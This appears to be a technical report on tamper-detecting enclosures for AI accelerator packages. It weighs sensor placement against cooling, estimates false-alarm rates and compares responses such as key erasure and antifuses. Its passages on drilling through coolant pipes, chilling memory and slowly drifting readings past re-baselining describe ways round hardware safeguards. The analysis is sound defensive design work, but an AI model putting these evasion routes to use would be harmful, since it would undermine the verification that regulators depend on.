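A module that stores a bank's cryptographic keys can sit inside layers of plastic because it gives off little heat. An accelerator sends more than a kilowatt out through the top of its package, the same side an attacker with a laser or ion beam wants to reach. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power chips such as smart cards, and that adapting enclosures to AI hardware may take substantial work. The difficulty depends mainly on whether the package has a lid and whether the tamper boundary runs inside or outside the cooler.

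### Lids on and lids off

According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), Nvidia's B200 and its upgraded version, the B300, have a metal lid that spreads heat and keeps the package from warping. Rubin, the next generation, has a two-part lid and a stiffener for further support against warping. The older H100 has no lid, and Nvidia's pictures show its bare dies inside a metal frame.

Google put a lid on the third generation of its TPU AI accelerator but used a bare-die package for the fourth, according to two of its engineers (Padilla and Iyengar, 2025, *Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling*). The fourth generation's cooler has a raised pedestal that touches the dies, which improves heat transfer.

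Heat leaving a lidded package crosses a thermal interface material (a soft or liquid filler that closes the microscopic gaps between two solid surfaces), the lid, and a second layer of filler before it reaches the cooler. Without the lid, it crosses only one layer of filler. Frore Systems, which makes coolers, calculates that removing Rubin's lid would cool the chip by up to 20 °C and raise its output per watt by up to 35 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C*. These figures come from the company's thermal model, and nobody has published matching measurements. Frore says that some cloud companies are exploring the idea, although a bare package is more likely to crack at the silicon bridges that join Rubin's two compute dies.

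Removing the lid to run the chip faster would be a serious problem for a tamper boundary, because a sensor in the lid could not distinguish an operator doing this from an attacker trying to see the silicon. A regulator who required the lid to stay on would deny operators any speed gained by removing it. For operators who leave the lid on, as Nvidia ships it, a sensor would raise the temperature only slightly.

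### About fifty degrees to share

Newer accelerators mostly use direct liquid cooling. Coolant flows through narrow channels in a cold plate, a copper block pressed against the package. Pipes carry the warm coolant to a distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps and heat exchangers, which transfers the heat to the building's water. Fans remove about 15 per cent of the heat in Blackwell's rack-scale server trays, but Rubin's trays have no fans.

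The temperature of the chip follows from a simple sum:

T_chip = T_coolant + Q × R

Here *Q* is the heat in watts and *R* is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees that each watt adds between the transistors and the coolant. The coolant can enter at up to 45 °C, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, and Frore assumes that the silicon must stay below 95 °C. With coolant at 45 °C, the temperature can rise by at most 50 °C, so at Rubin's highest power setting of 2,300 watts, *R* can be at most about 0.022 °C per watt.

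That figure leaves little margin. Wccftech's *Frore Systems Demos Liquidjet Coldplate With Up To 1950W TDP Cooling* describes a demonstration for Rubin in which the chip reached 80.5 °C with coolant at about 40 °C. If the heat load was the 1,950 watts in the title, the resistance was about 0.021 °C per watt, with an advanced cold plate and no sensors in the heat path.

Heat also costs money below the limit. Frore estimates that leakage, the current transistors waste even when idle, doubles with every 10 °C, and that cooling Rubin by 10 °C would yield about 15 per cent more output per watt. At the same clock speed, that gain would require leakage to be about 23 per cent of the chip's power. That seems high, and Frore profits if buyers believe it, so Frore's figure of 1.5 per cent per degree is best treated as an upper estimate.

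Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent for a guarantee mechanism in normal circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent with high-level support. At Frore's rate, a sensing layer could add about 1 °C in normal circumstances and about 3 °C under regulation.

### Why a plastic mesh would cook the chip

The drop in temperature across a flat layer is

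ΔT = Q × t / (k × A)

where *t* is the thickness of the layer, *A* its area and *k* the thermal conductivity of the material. Take a B200 that sends 1,200 watts through two dies with a combined area of 1,600 mm², and put 50 micrometres of polyimide on top, the plastic used in flexible circuits. Polyimide conducts about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, so

ΔT = 1,200 × 0.00005 / (0.2 × 0.0016) ≈ 190 °C

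This is almost four times the whole budget. The cover that Immler and colleagues tested in 2019 was 0.24 mm thick, and if only half of that was plastic, the temperature drop would be 450 °C. Moving the film to the outside of the lid would help, since the heat has spread out by the time it gets there. But even over 4,000 mm², 50 micrometres of polyimide would add 75 °C.

The same calculation gives very different results for other materials. The table uses typical conductivities and assumes that heat leaves each chip evenly across the same 1,600 mm².

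| Layer | Conductivity, W/(m·K) | Drop at 1,200 W (B200) | Drop at 2,300 W (Rubin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyimide, 50 µm | 0.2 | 190 °C | 360 °C |
| Polyimide, 1 µm | 0.2 | 3.8 °C | 7.2 °C |
| Glass (silicon dioxide), 2 µm | 1.4 | 1.1 °C | 2.1 °C |
| Alumina ceramic, 50 µm | 25 | 1.5 °C | 2.9 °C |
| Silicon, 50 µm | 120 | 0.3 °C | 0.6 °C |
| Aluminium nitride ceramic, 50 µm | 170 | 0.2 °C | 0.4 °C |
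| Copper, 50 µm | 400 | 0.1 °C | 0.2 °C |

Copper, silicon and aluminium nitride are therefore all possible, but plastic is not, except perhaps as an extremely thin film. A bare sheet of copper can't serve as a mesh, because the tracks must be insulated from one another and from any metal they touch. This requirement is stricter for Rubin, because the filler between its lid and cold plate is a liquid metal that would short-circuit exposed tracks. The liquid metal also corrodes copper, so Nvidia plates both surfaces with gold.

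If the mesh is a separate plate, mounting it requires another layer of filler, which can raise the chip's temperature more than the mesh itself does. In the B200, 25 micrometres of ordinary thermal paste with a conductivity of 5 W/m·K would add 3.8 °C, and the same thickness of liquid metal at 30 W/m·K would add 0.6 °C. Designers should therefore build the mesh tracks into an existing part.

The table also leaves out hot spots. Some regions of a die produce several times the average heat, and the temperature drop through a thin layer grows in proportion. A film that adds 1 °C on average might add 3 °C over the busiest circuits, where the chip is already closest to its temperature limit. This is a reason to keep the thickest insulation away from those circuits.

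### Four places for the boundary

Petrie and Aarne distinguish a boundary beneath the cooler, which must be very thin and conduct heat very well, from one that also encloses the cooler. The table divides these two types further and adds estimates for a 1,200-watt package.

| Position of the boundary | Opening for an attacker | Cost in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing layer in the lid, under the cold plate | Sides and underside of the package | About 1 °C if built into the lid, 3 to 6 °C as a separate plate |
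| Enclosure around package and cold plate | Two coolant pipes, each about 6 mm wide | Close to zero |
| The same, with a sealed coolant loop inside | No pipe, but a large wall to protect | 5 °C or more |
| Sensors in the silicon | Memory stacks and the gaps between dies | Under 1 °C |

In a package with a lid, the lid is the least disruptive place for the tracks. The manufacturer could deposit them on its underside between two layers of glass, each a micrometre thick. This would add 1.1 °C, about what Petrie and Aarne's lower estimate allows. A separate ceramic plate 0.2 mm thick would be easier to make and test on its own, but it needs an additional joint. Both versions leave the sides and the substrate to other sensors, and neither suits an operator who wants the lid removed.

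#### Pipes through the wall

If the enclosure also contains the cold plate, heat no longer has to pass through the mesh, so the designer can use thick plastic again. The coolant must still get in and out. If the water warms by 10 °C inside, removing 1,200 watts takes about 1.7 litres a minute, which requires a pipe about 6 mm wide at a flow speed of one metre per second.

A 6 mm pipe opening is much wider than the 0.3 mm holes that enclosure designers worry about, but it leads into the cold plate. An attacker who drained the plate and pushed a tool inside would find channels less than 0.1 mm wide in Rubin's version, with solid copper between them and the chip. It would be difficult to cut blindly through that copper without ruining the die a fraction of a millimetre below. A designer could add bends to stop a straight drill and wrap mesh around the necks of the pipes. Petrie and Aarne suggest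 a porous layer that lets the liquid through, which would require more pumping pressure and might clog. For air-cooled machines, they propose a metal-coated foam that blocks any direct line of sight, and using radio waves to sense the foam's shape.

The owner can also chill the memory through the coolant pipe, as in a cold-boot attack, without touching the enclosure. Any liquid-cooled package would therefore need a low-temperature alarm.

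Rubin's cooling would move this boundary from the package to the board. Chu and colleagues report that a single cold plate covers the whole board, including two GPUs, a central processor, memory modules and voltage regulators. An enclosure around that plate would hide the regulators, which helps against the voltage attacks on the pins, but it would also enclose parts unrelated to the secret.

Server makers used to attach cold plates when they assembled the finished machine, but for Rubin the plate goes on right after the board is populated. Nvidia will buy the plates centrally and has named four suppliers, according to Lee's *Nvidia standardizes Vera Rubin liquid cooling, names four cold plate suppliers*. A seal could be added at the same step, in a small number of factories, but the package would reach them unsealed. Unsealed delivery matters if an attacker can infiltrate the supply chain,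 but much less for smugglers, who mostly deal in finished products.

#### A closed loop inside the wall

Petrie and Aarne's other idea for liquid cooling is to circulate coolant inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to outside coolant through a heat exchanger at the wall. No pipe crosses the wall, so an attacker has no coolant channel to pass a tool through.

The second exchange adds temperature. Suppose the exchanger moves 5,000 watts per square metre for each degree of difference, a reasonable figure for water on both sides. Keeping the difference to 5 °C would then take

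A = 1,200 / (5,000 × 5) = 0.048 m²

or 480 square centimetres, nearly five times the area of a lid 100 mm square. The exchanger could be folded, but it would hardly fit on a package. It suits a board or tray better.

The larger area spreads the heat thirty times more thinly than the dies do, so 50 micrometres of polyimide, which would have added 190 °C on the silicon, adds only about 6 °C in the exchanger wall. This makes it possible to use a mesh made with ordinary flexible-circuit technology, which would add about 11 °C in total. At Frore's rate, that would reduce output per watt by some 16 per cent, a loss buyers would accept only with strong political backing.

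The loop also needs a pump, a moving part that nobody can replace without breaking the seal. It has to ship full, whereas Padilla and Iyengar describe shipping cooling equipment wet or dry as a choice that depends on temperature and pressure along the way. Water that froze in transit could burst the plate, so the loop would need antifreeze, which carries heat less well than water.

#### Sensors in the silicon

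On a bare die, the sensing layer can be a 50-micrometre silicon sheet with buried tracks, bonded to the back of the compute die with a micrometre of glass and no filler. In the B200 this would add about 0.8 °C, and thinning the die by 50 micrometres would reduce that by 0.3 °C. This is the only one of the four designs that still works with the lid removed.

A sensor bonded to the die also covers the least of the package, because it leaves out the memory stacks and the gaps between the dies. Its main job would be to protect the security processor, which occupies a small part of the die, so the designer could confine the tracks to that region. This would also keep the glass off most of the hot spots. However, the accelerator's designer and its foundry would have to change how they make the chip to add the sensor, whereas another company could in principle supply a lid.

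### When the cooler has to come off

Most maintenance of a liquid cooling system happens well away from the package, so a package seal would not interfere with it. Padilla and Iyengar list filtering, checking for corrosion and biological growth, detecting leaks and controlling pressure. Google's distribution cabinets each hold six pumping units, one of them a spare, and quick-release couplings let technicians isolate a unit for repair. Google reports that its liquid-cooled machines have been available 99.999 per cent of the time since 2020.

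Problems arise when a technician must lift the cold plate because its channels have clogged, a part beneath it has failed, or the filler has dried out or crept away from the hottest spots. If the boundary is at the lid, the technician wipes off the old filler, applies new filler and replaces the plate, as today. The filler between the dies and the lid stays sealed for the life of the package, which is already normal for a lidded chip. Silicon sensors allow the same work on a lidless package, but each cleaning brings tools into contact with the bare dies and perhaps the sensor.

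If the boundary includes the cold plate, a technician can't do any of this. Suppose one board in 200 needs its plate lifted each year. Scrapping those boards would remove about 2.5 per cent of the fleet over five years, already more than the 1 to 2 per cent that Petrie and Aarne think developers would tolerate in normal times. On Rubin, each scrapped board would take two GPUs and a central processor with it, and the memory modules that Nvidia put in sockets so that they could be swapped could no longer be replaced.

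Spare accelerators could make up for some failures. Petrie and Aarne note that this is easier in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's clusters, where the chips form a grid and a failed chip disrupts the routing of data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* acknowledges that sealed enclosures may stop developers from repairing their machines and says the tradeoff may be worthwhile, but does not estimate the loss.

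A repair centre could instead open the enclosure under supervision, erase the keys, fix the cooling and reseal the board with a new key. That works for a cloud company that trusts whoever runs the centre. A rival government would probably refuse to send its accelerators abroad for service, and a centre inside its own borders would be a good place to learn how to reopen the seal unnoticed. If the two sides don't trust each other to repair the accelerators, the boundary should therefore run under the cold plate.

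### Cooling that merges with the package

The cold plate is moving closer to the silicon. Rubin's has channels 100 micrometres apart, down from 150, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Might Switch Up Cooling Solutions With Next-Gen Rubin Ultra* reports a rumour that the version after it will bring the microchannels closer still to the dies. The logical end point is a microchannel lid, a single part that serves as both lid and cold plate. It would remove the outer layer of filler, which would free a few degrees of thermal margin, and a designer could use some of that margin for sensors. It would also put the coolant connections on the package, so a clogged channel would mean losing one package instead of a whole board.

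Researchers have etched coolant channels into the back of silicon since the early 1980s. If accelerators adopt this, the cap that holds the coolant in would be the natural place for a tamper mesh, because the liquid carries the heat away and little of it crosses the cap. But the floor of each channel would be thinner than today's die, so an attacker who got the cap off would have less silicon to remove before looking at the transistors.

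Power will keep rising. Tom's Hardware's *Frore's new LiquidJet coldplates are equipped to handle the spiralling power demands* gives 3,600 watts for Rubin Ultra and 4,400 for its successor, Feynman. The heat per unit of area matters more for a sensing layer than the total. Rubin Ultra has four compute dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frore shows off LiquidJet Nexus coldplate for Nvidia Vera Rubin*. If each is about 800 mm², the chip would give off 1.1 watts per square millimetre, compared with 1.4 for Rubin, and a layer that works on Rubin would also work on Rubin Ultra.

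A change in packaging could matter more than the extra watts. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Considering CoWoP (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Platform PCB) Package Starting With Rubin GR150 GPUs* describes a leaked roadmap in which Nvidia is considering a design that mounts the interposer directly on the circuit board, with no substrate or lid, and presses the cooler straight onto the dies. The current Rubin still has a lid. If a later generation adopted the design, the mesh would have no substrate below it or lid above it, and the board would be the smallest unit a manufacturer could enclose.

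## How often would the sensors raise a false alarm?

A tamper sensor in the lid would sit a few millimetres above silicon that heats and cools with every job. Heat changes the sensor's readings by stretching its tracks, bending the package and ageing the resin and solder. If an honest owner's workload changes the readings as much as a drill does, the sensor will either raise false alarms or miss attacks. Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for sensors in an accelerator package, but a rough estimate is possible because manufacturers have measured how much these packages bend and where they crack, and researchers have tested larger enclosures in heat and damp.

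### Materials that expand at different rates

Suppose a manufacturer glues a ceramic mesh plate under a copper lid 100 mm square. Aluminium nitride, a suitable ceramic, expands by about 4.5 parts per million for each degree, and copper by about 17, so the difference is roughly 12. If the package warms by 75 °C, from 20 to 95 °C, a point at the edge, 50 mm from the centre, would move by

50 mm × 0.000012 × 75 = 0.045 mm

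or 45 micrometres, relative to the copper if both parts could expand freely. That is almost half the width of a 0.1 mm mesh track. If the two layers of a mesh were on different parts, tracks that covered the gaps in the other layer when cold would partly uncover them when hot. Both layers should therefore be on the same piece of material.

The glue stops the parts from sliding freely, so they strain and bend instead. The strain is at most 0.09 per cent, which would change the resistance of a copper track by about 0.18 per cent. Bypassing 10 mm of a one-metre loop changes its resistance by 1 per cent, so strain alone would not hide such a bypass.

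Temperature changes could hide the bypass, because warming copper by 75 °C raises its resistance by about 29 per cent. Comparing neighbouring loops removes most of this effect, but a 2.6 °C difference between two loops looks the same as the bypass. Loops over a busy compute die and loops over the memory could easily differ in temperature by more than that.

Capacitance readings change less with heat. A plastic insulator might thicken by 0.3 per cent over the same 75 °C, which would lower the capacitance by a similar amount. A 0.3 mm hole would change the capacitance at one crossing by 0.7 per cent, more than twice as much.

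### What cracks after a thousand cycles

The strongest evidence on ageing comes from thermal cycling, in which manufacturers repeatedly chill and heat a package, typically between −40 and 125 °C. *2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package* (Yip, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) describes such tests at the chip designer MediaTek on an 85 mm square package with two silicon interposers. One version had four memory stacks on each interposer, and the other had two stacks and two blank pieces of silicon.

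The version with blank silicon failed within 200 cycles. Its underfill cracked at the corners of the interposers, where the stress is greatest, and such cracks can spread into the substrate. The team then made the solder bumps taller and halved the interposer's thickness to 50 micrometres. The thinner interposer reduced the simulated corner stress by 20 per cent. The new version passed 1,000 cycles, 1,000 hours at 150 °C, and 264 hours at 110 °C and 85 per cent humidity.

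A common rule for solder converts test cycles into cycles in service:

N_use = N_test × (ΔT_test / ΔT_use)²

The test range is 165 °C. If each job warms the package by 50 °C, 1,000 test cycles correspond to about 10,900 jobs, or three years at ten jobs a day. The exponent of 2 is approximate, and a package that passes may last much longer, but the test does not demonstrate a large margin.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023) report TSMC tests that are closer to what a sensor would need in *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*. In a 70 by 76 mm package with space for eight HBM stacks, they wired solder bumps and vertical connections in series, much like the loops of a mesh, and found no significant change in resistance after 1,500 cycles. Metal connections in a package can evidently stay unbroken for years, so a sensor that only detects cut tracks should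 raise few false alarms. The result is less reassuring for a sensor that must detect a 1 per cent change, because a joint can pass a reliability test while its resistance drifts.

Underfill sensors would have to tolerate damage that no attacker caused. Lin and Landin, in *Innovative failure analysis solutions for advanced packaging*, list voids and poor adhesion as causes of underfill peeling away in high-power AI processors. The pair of facing pads suggested for the underfill would have a capacitance of about 3 femtofarads with resin between them and 1 without. A crack one micrometre wide between the pads would lower the reading by about 12 per cent. If the alarm level were 2 femtofarads, only a crack wider than about 3.7 micrometres would set it off.

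Pressure from the cooler matters much less. A few hundred kilopascals would compress a stiff plastic film by about 0.01 per cent.

### Bigger packages, more bending

Warpage is the bending that results when joined materials expand by different amounts. Yip's team measured 198 micrometres of warpage at room temperature in the version with four memory stacks per interposer, and 250 in the one with blank silicon. At 250 °C, near soldering temperature, both bent the other way, by 153 and 173 micrometres respectively. If warpage changes at a roughly constant rate with temperature, warming the first version from 25 to 95 °C would move its surface by about 110 micrometres, although the circuit board would restrain some of this movement.

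That bending has little effect on a mesh in the lid. A bow of 110 micrometres across the package's 120 mm diagonal stretches the surface of a lid 2 mm thick by about 0.006 per cent, far too little to resemble an attack. The joints between lid and substrate are more vulnerable. Immler and colleagues describe a commercial security module from HP whose covers press against the circuit board, so that prying them off opens electrical contacts. In a package that bends, contacts like these could open without an attack. A designer would need joints that stay connected as they flex.

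Some adhesives can follow such movement. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) report in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* that TSMC developed new sealants to hold coolant against the silicon despite warpage. The test package passed a moisture test without leaking.

The problem grows with the package, because the corners get farther from the centre. According to 3D InCites (2024), TSMC's packages with 5.5-reticle interposers (a reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once) need a substrate 100 mm square. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that TSMC now mass-produces this size with yields above 98 per cent. The roadmap extends to interposers of 9.5 reticles in 2027, on a substrate of 120 by 150 mm, and 14 reticles in 2028.

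TSMC has also tested a 91 mm package that puts several wiring layers between the dies and the substrate to absorb the mismatch. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a warpage of 65 micrometres at room temperature for a version with a lid. The warpage of a version with more compute dies and a stiffening ring stayed within 200 micrometres. Hou, Lee and colleagues prefer the ring because it lets a heat sink touch the dies directly, but it would leave no lid to put a sensor in.

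The last column below repeats the earlier calculation for the corner of each package, with the same 12 parts per million and 75 °C.

| Package | Size | Reported warpage at room temperature | Free movement at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaTek test package | 85 × 85 mm | 198 to 250 µm | 54 µm |
| TSMC test package with lid | 91 × 91 mm | 65 µm | 58 µm |
| TSMC, 5.5 reticles, in production | 100 × 100 mm | – | 64 µm |
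| TSMC, 9.5 reticles, planned for 2027 | 120 × 150 mm | – | 86 µm |
| Intel test package | 240 × 240 mm | "Severe", judged by eye | 153 µm |

The judgement on Intel's sample comes from Ahmad and colleagues, who saw the sample at a conference in 2026. Intel has also proposed building the heat spreader of a very large package from several simpler parts, partly to keep the package flatter. Each joint between the parts would be another seam for a tamper boundary to cover.

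Glass interposers would cause more false alarms. They cost less than silicon ones, but *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) reports that they warp about ten times as much.

Warpage may already have led Nvidia to change a product. Nvidia had planned Rubin Ultra with four compute dies in one package, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* says the company switched to two because of "manufacturing execution concerns". Wccftech blames severe yield and warpage problems and says Nvidia will combine the smaller packages on the circuit board. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relays a Taiwanese newspaper's report that foundry planning is based on two dies. None of these accounts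 comes from Nvidia. If they are right, the change helps tamper protection, because two smaller lids would be easier to fit with sensors than one very large one.

### Where to set the limit

A sensor compares each reading with a reference and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit. The design by Immler and colleagues applies three limits while the device runs. It takes a reference at power-on and limits how far each cell's reading may change from it. It also limits how much a cell's reading may change from one measurement to the next. Finally, it raises an alarm if any capacitor's total capacitance differs from the average by more than 15 per cent. The team leaves the first two limits for the designer to choose.

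Their measurements show how hard the choice is. Random noise in an averaged reading has a standard deviation of about 39 units, and an unrepaired 0.3 mm hole moves at least 23 cells by 500 units or more. A designer might set the limit halfway, at 250 units, which is 6.4 standard deviations. If the noise follows a normal distribution, one reading of one cell exceeds that limit about 1.5 times in ten billion. With 128 cells and a check every ten minutes, the yearly chance of a false alarm is

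1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 128 × 52,560 ≈ 0.001

or 0.1 per cent.

This result does not hold if the readings drift with temperature. A drift of 130 units, the most that Immler's team allowed for, would leave a cell only 120 units, or 3.1 standard deviations, from the limit, and noise would push the cell past it about once a week. Raising the limit to 380 units restores the margin, but a 130-unit drift could then hide a 500-unit change in the opposite direction. No single limit can distinguish a hole from the drifts of over 700 units that Garb and colleagues found.

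Compensation is therefore more important than a precise limit. Immler's device subtracts the average of 16 cells from each of them, which removes any change they share. A designer can also use temperature sensors, which a GPU already has, to predict the reading:

X_corrected = X − b × (T − T₀)

Here *X* is the reading, *T* is the temperature near that cell, *T₀* is the temperature at which the factory took the reference, and *b* is the cell's measured change per degree. This correction works only if the temperature sensor is close to the cell. A reference cell exposed to the same heat but out of a drill's reach, for example on the inside of the lid, would also help.

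The shape of a change also helps distinguish a hole, which disturbs a whole row and column of cells, from heat from a busy die, which changes a patch. An alarm that required several cells in a line to change could tolerate more drift in each cell. But a careful repair leaves fewer damaged cells, so this rule would also help a skilled attacker.

Repeating a measurement reduces false alarms from noise but not from drift. If an alarm requires two consecutive readings above the limit and their noise is independent, a false-alarm probability of 1 in 7,000 per reading gives about 1 in 50 million for the pair. But drift can affect both readings, since a lid that is too warm at the first is probably still too warm at the second.

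### Following slow change without following an attacker

Resin hardens, solder weakens and tracks corrode over years, so a fixed reference gradually becomes wrong. The usual remedy is to re-baseline, which means moving the reference a little towards each new reading:

R_new = R + a × (X − R)

A small *a* makes the reference follow the readings slowly. An attacker can exploit the moving reference by changing the mesh gradually, for example by thinning a coating or softening resin with a solvent, and keeping each reading just inside the limit. If the limit is *L*, the reference can move by up to *a* × *L* per reading without raising an alarm.

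With *a* at 0.001, a limit of 250 units and a reading every ten minutes, an attacker could shift a cell by 500 units in two weeks. If the reference took about a year to catch up (*a* = 1/52,560), the same shift would take two years. A reference that slow could probably still follow ageing, since most cells in Immler's ageing tests ended within 30 units of their starting values. A limit on the total distance from the factory reading would stop the slow attack, but a device that ages unusually would eventually raise a false alarm.

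Re-baselining does not prevent false alarms from sudden damage that occurs while the power is off, because the next reading will differ sharply from the stored reference. It also cannot keep up with temperature changes, which alter the readings within minutes.

### What existing enclosures tolerate

Makers of commercial security modules avoid false alarms partly by keeping the modules out of harsh conditions. According to Immler and colleagues, IBM specified its 4765 module for only 10 to 35 °C. Battery-powered sensors must keep monitoring in transit, where temperature and vibration can set off a false alarm, so makers usually send the modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. A data-centre operator could not keep accelerators within such a narrow temperature range, since even the coolant may be at 45 °C.

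The key-producing covers worked at up to 60 °C in Immler's tests, which were less demanding than an accelerator's conditions. The perfect detection that Götte and Scheuermann report for reflectometry does not establish a low false alarm rate, because a detector that raised an alarm at every reading would also detect all tampering. A useful test would run the monitor for months on a lid that heats and cools with real workloads.

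### One attack among a hundred alarms

Even a sensor with few false alarms produces mostly false ones if attacks are rare. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose 100,000 accelerators carry sensors, each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, and one attack occurs in the whole fleet. If the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, the yearly totals are

false alarms: 100,000 × 0.001 = 100
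detected attacks: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

About 1 per cent of alarms are real (0.99 / (100 + 0.99)). That share depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate and the number of attacks, because raising detection to 100 per cent would add only 0.01 real alarms.

| False alarms per device per year | Attacks per year | False alarms | Detected attacks | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.1% |
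| 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 99 | 50% |

The last row describes an owner who tampers with many chips. A regulator who sees 100 alarms from one company and almost none from others has good reason to investigate, even though each alarm is weak evidence on its own.

Confirming such a low rate before sale would be expensive. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly rate is below 0.1 per cent, a manufacturer would have to run about 3,000 devices for a year without a false alarm. At $30,000 each, they would cost $90 million. *Module Stress Reduction for 2.5D TSV-Based Heterogeneous Package* explains that rising die and substrate costs make it hard to test enough samples, so its engineers simulate the stress instead. Hou's early reliability tests used one or two packages each. Simulation can show where resin will crack but not how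 often a sensor will misread. A manufacturer could instead ship the sensors with the automatic response switched off and record their alarms for a year. Showing a rate of 0.001 per cent this way would take about 300,000 device-years, or three years of records from the whole fleet.

Whether 100 false alarms a year are acceptable depends on the response. If each alarm destroyed an accelerator, the loss would be $3 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of a $3 billion fleet. That is well below the 1 to 2 per cent that Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept in normal times. But a training run using all 100,000 accelerators would lose one about every four days. If a treaty treated each alarm as a violation, about 99 accusations in 100 would be wrong.

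The calculation above treats devices as independent, but a failed pump can overheat thousands of packages within minutes. Irreversible responses are much more dangerous when false alarms happen together like this. One version of HP's module erases its keys whenever the temperature leaves a set range, and the same rule in an accelerator fleet could erase every key in the building after a cooling failure. A package should therefore permanently disable itself only after detecting signs that heat alone is unlikely to produce, such as several cut tracks that are still open after it has cooled.

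## What should the package do when it detects tampering, and what if it has no power?

The right response to tampering depends on what the boundary is for. A cloud customer wants the keys and model weights erased before anyone can copy them. An inspector who checks how an owner has used its chips only needs to learn of the breach, perhaps a few days later. A regulator who restricts future use needs the chip to stop working permanently.

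Makers of programmable chips already let customers choose how a chip responds to tampering. For its Agilex FPGAs, Intel (2021) lists a device lock, a lock that also erases the loaded configuration, and a lock that erases both the configuration and the key in battery-backed memory. AMD's *PLM Secure Lockdown Flow* (2025) offers similar choices, including a lockdown in which the chip disconnects its inputs and outputs. The proposals for AI accelerators go further. The times in the table are rough estimates.

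| Response | Time to act | Can anyone undo it? | Evidence it leaves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Microseconds | Usually, by a restart | A log entry, if it survives | Secrets stay in the chip |
| Zeroization | Microseconds for a key | Only by installing a new key | Attestation fails | The chip may still compute |
| Missed "all OK" signal | Hours or days | Yes, after an inspection | A gap in the record | Someone has to investigate |
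| Antifuses | Milliseconds | No | Altered links, visible in a laboratory | Needs a redesigned die |
| Over-voltage | Milliseconds | No | Burnt circuits, as after an ordinary fault | May leave fused keys readable |
| Physical destruction | Milliseconds | No | Obvious | Danger to people nearby |

### Erasing keys and weights

According to *Tamper Resistance*, navies once weighted their codebooks so that they would sink when crews threw them overboard. But enemies often captured keys by surprise, so designers built cipher machines that erased their settings when someone opened the case. A chip can do the same by overwriting a 256-bit key in a few clock cycles, which immediately makes everything encrypted under that key unreadable.

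Model weights take longer to erase, because HBM apparently holds them as plaintext. Overwriting the H100's 80 gigabytes at 3 terabytes a second takes about 27 milliseconds. At 500 watts, that uses about 13 joules, while the 5 millifarads of capacitance assumed earlier for the main supply store only 0.0016 joules at 0.8 volts. An attacker who cuts the power first therefore prevents the overwrite. The weights then fade within seconds, or more slowly if the attacker has chilled the package.

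Fuses keep their contents without power. To erase a fused key, the chip has to blow the remaining fuses so that every bit reads the same. If half of a 256-bit key's fuses are intact and each takes 10 microseconds to blow, erasing the key takes 1.3 milliseconds. An unpowered H100 can't blow its fuses, so an attacker who opened one would find them as the factory left them.

A thief may not care if a GPU loses its key, because an H100 that can no longer attest can still multiply matrices, and a black-market buyer has little use for its signature. IBM's 4769 security module also disables itself. If any of its tamper sensors triggers, "by tampering or accident" (IBM, 2021), the module erases the key that proves it is genuine and permanently stops working. But a GPU that only checked for a key before starting would be vulnerable to voltage attacks that skip such checks.

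Encrypting something the chip cannot run without is safer. Petrie and Aarne consider firmware, though a single leak would defeat that protection on every chip, and also an accelerator's tuned coefficients. If the coefficients differ from chip to chip, a thief would have to retune each chip, which would be slow but possible for anyone who obtained the tuning procedure.

### A signal that stops arriving

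Erasing a key protects it but does not warn others to stop trusting the device. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any accelerator that misses one. The signal could be a fresh random number signed with the attestation key, so that an attacker could not replay an old one. Once the key is erased, the device can no longer produce a valid signal, so it does not have to send an alarm. An attacker gains nothing by cutting the network cable, because that also stops the signal.

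The drawback is the work of investigating units that stop signing. If 1 per cent of 100,000 accelerators break each year, about 1,000 stop signing for ordinary reasons, ten times the 100 false alarms estimated earlier for sensors. Owners would have to keep every dead unit for an inspector, and a company that could not produce them would look more suspicious than one with many failures. The signal can also wrongly suggest that an accelerator is secure if a thief copies the key before any sensor reacts, since the copy can keep signing from another computer.

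### Disabling the chip for good

An antifuse is a tiny insulating link that a high voltage turns into a permanent connection. Petrie and Aarne describe a chip that has thousands or millions of antifuses spread through its logic and works only while they are in the right state. If the chip detected a breach, it would disable itself by converting large numbers of them.

Suppose each antifuse takes 10 microseconds and one microjoule to convert. Converting a million of them one at a time would take 10 seconds. To finish in 10 milliseconds, the chip would have to convert a thousand at once, which would draw 100 watts. The million conversions would use one joule in total. If the power had just failed, a capacitor would have to supply that energy, and at 12 volts it would need about 14 millifarads, which is too bulky for a package. With only a thousand antifuses, the chip would need just 14 microfarads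 and could convert them one after another in the same 10 milliseconds. At ten minutes per ion-beam edit, an attacker would need about a week to undo a thousand on one chip.

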